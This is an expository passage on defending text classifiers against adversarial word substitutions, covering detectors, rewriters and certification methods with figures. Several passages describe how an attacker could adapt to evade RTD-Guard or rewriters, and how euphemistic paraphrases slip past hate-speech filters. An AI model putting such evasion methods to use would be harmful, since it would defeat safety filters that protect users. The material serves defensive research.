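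Deleting a letter can split a word into unfamiliar tokens, which moves its embeddings much further than 0.0001. Cohen and colleagues therefore made a second version of their method for character edits, which lists every possible one-character edit of a text and uses the gradient to pick the one likely to raise the loss most. They tested both versions with LoRA on 1,000 examples from BLESS, where the classifier decides how two words are related. With a letter deleted, accuracy was 60.7% after ordinary training, 60.8% after training on changed embeddings and 65.1% after training that included the character edits. With two letters swapped, the figures were 56.8%, 57.2% and 62.8%. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed between 89.6% and 89.8%.

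The new version recovered only about a sixth of the accuracy lost to the missing letter. Cohen and colleagues did not search for test edits that would fool the classifier, so an attacker who chose the most damaging letter to delete would probably lower these scores further.

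## Filtering inputs and certifying predictions

Adversarial training requires access to the classifier's weights, which developers who rent a classifier through an online service do not have. They can still inspect or repair each text before passing it to the classifier. Researchers test these defences by attacking them, but an attack may fail only because it searched poorly for alterations that would work. Certification avoids this problem by proving that no alteration of a specified kind can change a prediction.

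### Detecting replaced words

Word-substitution attacks often leave words that do not quite fit their context, such as "wondrous" in "wondrous acting". ELECTRA, one of the encoders tested on AdvGLUE, learned to spot such words during pre-training. Its developers trained two networks together. One hides about 15% of the tokens in a text and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that each token is a replacement.

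Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use this discriminator as a detector without training it further. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens that the discriminator finds most suspicious and runs the classifier on both the received text x and the masked text x_m. If c is the label the classifier gave to x, the detection score is

$$S=\big(p_c(x)-p_c(x_m)\big)^2$$

The default setting raises an alarm when S exceeds 0.09, which means that the probability of c has moved by more than 0.3.

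In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about phishing. This changed the classifier's label from science and technology to world news, which it gave a probability of 0.54. After masking, the classifier gave science and technology a probability of 0.96, leaving at most 0.04 for world news. The score was therefore at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

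The table shows the share of altered AG News texts that each of four detectors caught when set to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered texts.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TextFooler, stricter constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 31.4% |
| Rare words replaced by common synonyms | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| Words with large gradients masked | 95.4% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
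| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |

Across AG News, IMDB and Yelp, RTD-Guard detected 96.3% to 100% of the altered texts. The gradient method was nearly as good in some tests, but it needs the classifier's weights. It also masks the words that matter most to the prediction, which in an unaltered review are often the words that express the opinion. Zhu and colleagues found that masking more words made this method less accurate on unaltered texts, while RTD-Guard's performance held steady or improved.

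A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for a filter that handles many messages. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are altered. A detector that catches 98% of them finds 98, but it also flags 990 of the 9,900 unaltered messages, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. If the developer blocks every flagged message, most of the people affected will be ordinary users.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector. The altered texts came from an existing collection of attacks on an unprotected BERT classifier. These attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so the wrong label often has only a narrow lead, and masking a few words can easily reverse it. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could keep changing words until the wrong label stayed the same with any five words masked. ELECTRA's discriminator is also public, so the attacker could use it to reject replacements that look suspicious.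 Zhu and colleagues did not test either strategy, so the high detection rates are weak evidence of protection against an attacker who adapts.

### Rewriting suspect text

A rewriter tries to restore texts that a detector would only flag for someone else to handle. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a T5 model called ATINTER to do this. It extends the idea behind spelling repair to whole words.

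They ran TextFooler on the training texts and saved every version it produced on the way to a successful attack. If TextFooler changed "superb" and then "gripping", the training data contained the text with one change and the text with both, each paired with the original. They also paired unaltered texts with themselves so that ATINTER would learn when to leave a text unchanged.

The table gives results for BERT before and after Gupta and colleagues added the rewriter. The last three columns show attack success rates. DeepWordBug changes characters inside words.

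| Dataset | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BAE | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% → 92.0% | 95.2% → 76.0% | 66.1% → 65.8% | 81.4% → 74.7% |
| MR | 84.2% → 84.3% | 89.3% → 78.9% | 61.6% → 61.4% | 77.7% → 67.5% |
| AG News | 94.9% → 94.7% | 81.8% → 27.0% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 61.1% → 50.3% |
| MNLI | 83.5% → 83.0% | 98.9% → 83.9% | 80.7% → 79.6% | 95.8% → 90.5% |

ATINTER did almost no harm to unaltered texts. On AG News, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from about 17% to 69%, but on SST-2 only from 4% to 22%. It hardly helped against BAE, whose replacements come from a language model and often change a review's meaning so that no rewriter can recover the original opinion.

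This test was harder than RTD-Guard's because the attacks queried the rewriter and the classifier together. TextFooler needed an average of 137 queries per SST-2 sentence with ATINTER and 95 without it. However, these were standard attacks, not designed to exploit the rewriter. Gupta and colleagues expect an attack designed to do so to be difficult, since the attacker cannot see the rewriter's probabilities, but they did not try one and advise users to check. An attacker could also train a similar rewriter from the public T5 model and practise attacks on it.

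### Bounds on every permitted substitution

Jia and colleagues calculated limits on their film-review classifiers' scores that cover all permitted word substitutions at once, instead of trying substitutions one by one. Their method, interval bound propagation, first finds the lowest and highest values that each number in a word's embedding can take across the words an attacker is permitted to use. It then calculates the lowest and highest possible outputs of each layer in turn, up to the final score.

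Take a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights w, adds the products and then adds a constant b. If input i lies between l_i and u_i, the lowest possible output is

$$b+\sum_{w_i>0}w_i\,l_i+\sum_{w_i<0}w_i\,u_i$$

because a positive weight gives its smallest product at the lower end of the range and a negative weight at the upper end. Swapping l and u gives the highest output.

Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, the constant is 0.5, and the inputs lie in [0.1, 0.4] and [0.2, 0.5]. The lowest score is 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.2, and the highest is 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.1. If the classifier outputs "positive" whenever the score is above zero, no permitted substitution can change the output to "negative".

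These limits can be too cautious. Suppose the attacker has only three words to choose from, with embeddings (0.1, 0.2), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5). Their scores are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, so the true minimum is 0.5. The calculated minimum of 0.2 comes from (0.1, 0.5), a combination that no permitted word has. If the constant were 0.2, all three words would still give positive scores, but the lower limit would be −0.1, so the method could not certify the text.

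Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the method proves that no permitted alteration changes the label. It errs in the opposite direction from accuracy under attack:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;1-\text{worst-case error}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

A weak proof makes the left-hand figure too low, and a weak search makes the right-hand figure too high. When the two figures are close, a researcher knows the worst-case error almost exactly.

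Interval bounds get looser from layer to layer. Suppose two parts of a layer each copy the same input, which lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but interval bounds treat the copies as independent and give a range from −0.3 to 0.3. Jia and colleagues found that training the network to keep the bounds small makes them much tighter. *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (Jia, 2020) describes this as minimising an upper bound on the loss that the worst permitted alteration can cause. Adversarial training, by contrast, lowers the loss only on the alterations that its search finds.

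With this training, the classifiers reached 75% accuracy under attack on both IMDB and SNLI. On IMDB, ordinary training gave 12%, and adding altered texts to the training data gave 41%. These were small networks, however, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the method gave no usable result for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

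### Voting on masked copies

Randomised smoothing avoids this difficulty because it uses only the network's outputs. The developer makes many randomly changed copies of a text, has the classifier label each one, and takes the most common label. RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2021, makes the copies by masking most of the words.

The guarantee comes from counting how often a copy shows a word that the attacker changed. Suppose each copy keeps s of the text's n words and the attacker has replaced d words. The probability that at least one replaced word is visible is

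$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{n-d}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}$$

where the lower binomial coefficient counts all the ways to choose the visible words and the upper one counts the ways that avoid every replaced word. With 20 words, 2 kept and 2 replaced, this is 1 − 153/190, or about 19.5%.

In the other 80.5% of cases, the copy is identical to one made from the original text, so the classifier gives it the same label. The attacker can therefore change at most 19.5% of the votes. A label with more than 69.5% of the votes on the original text keeps more than half of them, whichever two words the attacker replaces. The table shows the share of votes a label needs in other cases.

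| Words replaced, out of 20 | Votes needed with 2 words kept | Votes needed with 5 words kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 69.5% | 94.7% |
| 3 | 78.4% | No guarantee |
| 5 | 94.7% | No guarantee |

Keeping fewer words strengthens the guarantee but gives the classifier less information. Two words kept from a review may include "superb", but they may also be "story" and "with", which provide no basis for a prediction.

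The replacements do not have to be synonyms, so the guarantee also covers misspellings and nonsense words. However, if an attacker changes "gripping" and "superb" to "dull" and "dreadful", the review's correct label changes, while a certified classifier must still output "positive". A guarantee for arbitrary replacements is therefore useful only when the attacker can change too few words to alter the correct label.

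With 20 words and 2 kept, there are only 190 possible copies, and the classifier could label all of them. A longer review has far too many, so the developer has to estimate the vote from a sample. If the classifier labels 720 of 1,000 sampled copies "positive", the estimated share is 72%, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 69%. Certifying the text against two replacements requires 69.5%, so the method cannot certify it. With 750 positive labels, the lower end is about 72% and the method can certify the text. This certificate has 95% confidence because it relies on a sample, whereas an interval bound involves no sampling.

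### What each certificate covers

SAFER classifies copies of a text with random synonym replacements and takes a vote. It guarantees the resulting label only against substitutions from a fixed list. With BERT, its certified accuracy on IMDB was 87.35%. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* argues that the random replacements connect many unrelated words, which makes it harder for the classifier to tell texts apart. In its tests, making SAFER more robust lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

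CISS, the method proposed in the same paper, certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews against word substitutions. It did better than the other methods in that comparison, but its IMDB figure is lower than SAFER's earlier result. Certified accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the permitted substitutions and other settings match.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adapts masking to large language models. A language model first removes the less important words from the input. CluCERT then makes copies of the shortened text, hiding some words in each and filling the gaps with similar words. It discards copies whose meaning seems to have changed and chooses the label by a vote among the predictions for the remaining copies.

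Wang and colleagues measured the average certified radius, the number of word replacements a prediction is certified to withstand, averaged over the test texts. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, CluCERT's radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for RanMASK. With Vicuna, clean accuracy on SST-2 was 91.0% for CluCERT and 84.2% for RanMASK. Filling the gaps with similar words therefore seems to avoid much of the accuracy loss that masking causes on ordinary texts.

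However, CluCERT's certificates are less secure than RanMASK's. RanMASK's basic bound assumes that every copy showing a replaced word could change its vote. Wang and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor γ to account for the chance that the vote changes, and they set γ to roughly the label's share of the votes. If "positive" has 65% of the votes, the estimated loss is 0.65 × 19.5%, or 12.7%. That leaves 52.3%, which is enough for a certificate. Under the basic bound, the loss would be the full 19.5%, leaving 45.5%, which is not enough.

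This shortcut assumes that the classifier's vote on a copy is independent of whether the copy shows a replaced word. An attacker will choose words for which this is false. Suppose the classifier votes "positive" on 95% of the copies that show "gripping" or "superb". Replacing both words could then take 18.5% of the votes from "positive" and leave it with 46.5%, below half.

The proof also requires that a hidden word have no influence on the copy. But a synonym that fills a gap has to resemble the hidden word, so the attacker's replacement could still affect the copy. The certificate applies to the shortened text, and if the attacker's change leads the language model to remove different words, one replacement in the original could become several in the shortened version.

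S-GBT limits how steeply a classifier's score can change as the embeddings change, and how quickly that steepness itself can change. The attacker may replace each word with one of up to eight close neighbours in GloVe's embeddings. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, derive the limits for recurrent and convolutional networks, but not for transformers such as BERT. If M_j is the greatest slope for embedding number j, T_jk the greatest curvature for numbers j and k, and δ the change in the embeddings, they show that the score changes by at most

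$$\sum_j M_j|\delta_j|+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k}T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

M_j bounds the slope everywhere, so the first sum is already a valid bound, and adding the second can only loosen it. Any benefit from controlling curvature must therefore come from its effect on training.

Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of up to 90.7%. This is the share of 1,000 correctly classified texts that kept their label under an attack, not certified accuracy in the usual sense. The 90.7% comes from a convolutional network that sorts Yahoo! Answers questions by topic and has a clean accuracy of 63.3%. Multiplying the two gives an accuracy under attack of 57.4%. An earlier method that limits only the slope reaches 49.0% by the same calculation, so the improvement is about 8 points rather than the reported 23.4. On IMDB, the convolutional network trained with S-GBT is slightly less accurate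 under the same attack than the earlier method, at 73.3% against 76.0%, because its clean accuracy is more than ten points lower.

| Method | Permitted changes | Clean accuracy | Robustness result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Any number of words, each from a list of similar words | 81.7% (IMDB, convolutional network tested by Bouri and colleagues) | 75% under attack (IMDB) |
| SAFER | Listed synonyms | Fell from 96% to 82% in one comparison | 87.35% certified (IMDB, BERT) |
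| RanMASK | A limited number of words, replaced by anything | 84.2% (SST-2, Vicuna) | Average radius of 1.24 words (SST-2, GPT-3.5) |
| CluCERT | A limited number of words in the shortened text | 91.0% (SST-2, Vicuna) | Average radius of 1.58 words (SST-2, GPT-3.5), under an independence assumption |
| S-GBT | Up to eight close neighbours per word | 79.4% (IMDB, convolutional network) | 73.3% under attack (IMDB), no certified share |

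### Paraphrases outside the permitted set

A certificate for listed synonyms covers only the versions of a text in S(x). *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that recognised "I want to kill you" as hateful but did not recognise "I would love to send you to heaven today". The second sentence has more words and a different structure, so one-for-one replacements cannot produce it from the first. A classifier could therefore be certified against every listed synonym in the threat and still miss the paraphrase.

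Adding more synonyms to the list does not solve this, and it makes certification harder by widening the intervals. Text-CRS, another smoothing method, extends certification to inserted, deleted and reordered words, but a guarantee for a limited number of such edits leaves out most free paraphrases. This gap matters more for some classifiers than for others. Chai and colleagues cite tests in which rephrasing by a language model succeeded 15.7% of the time against a BERT misinformation detector and 90.7% against a hate speech detector.

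Chai and colleagues' own defence has a language model write new versions of each incoming text, then averages the classifier's probabilities over the original and the new versions. Suppose an altered threat gets a probability of 0.1 of being harmful, and four new versions get 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.7. The average is 0.67, so the classifier flags the message. They prove a lower limit on the chance of a correct answer, and this limit rises with the number of versions.

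The proof works without a list of permitted edits, but it assumes that the new versions keep the original meaning and that the classifier usually classifies such versions correctly. But the language model receives only the attacker's wording. If it keeps the euphemism about heaven in every version, the classifier may misclassify them all.

### The cost on large models

Interval bounds add little computation to a small network, but they loosen over many layers and become too loose to use on large ones. Smoothing works with any model that returns a label, including one behind a paid interface, but the developer has to pay for every vote. Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 copies per text. If a review and its instruction total 300 tokens and the text is not shortened, one label takes 300,000 tokens. A million reviews would take 300 billion tokens, about the size of the Pythia models' pre-training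 collection.

The developer cannot avoid this extra computation by certifying the classifier once and then running it normally, because the guarantee applies to the vote and not to a single answer. CluCERT reduces the computation by shortening the text and by looking up synonyms instead of generating them with a language model. It prepared its copies about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method that uses a language model to fill the gaps, but the classifier still has to label the copies.

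Filters need much less computation. RTD-Guard and its classifier took 35.3 seconds to process 2,444 news texts, about four times as long as the classifier alone. ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains the classifier. Larger rewriters gave better protection. Averaged over five attacks on SST-2, the attacks' success rate fell from 78.1% with a rewriter of 60 million weights to 54.1% with one of 3 billion, which has about 27 times as many weights as the BERT classifier it protects.
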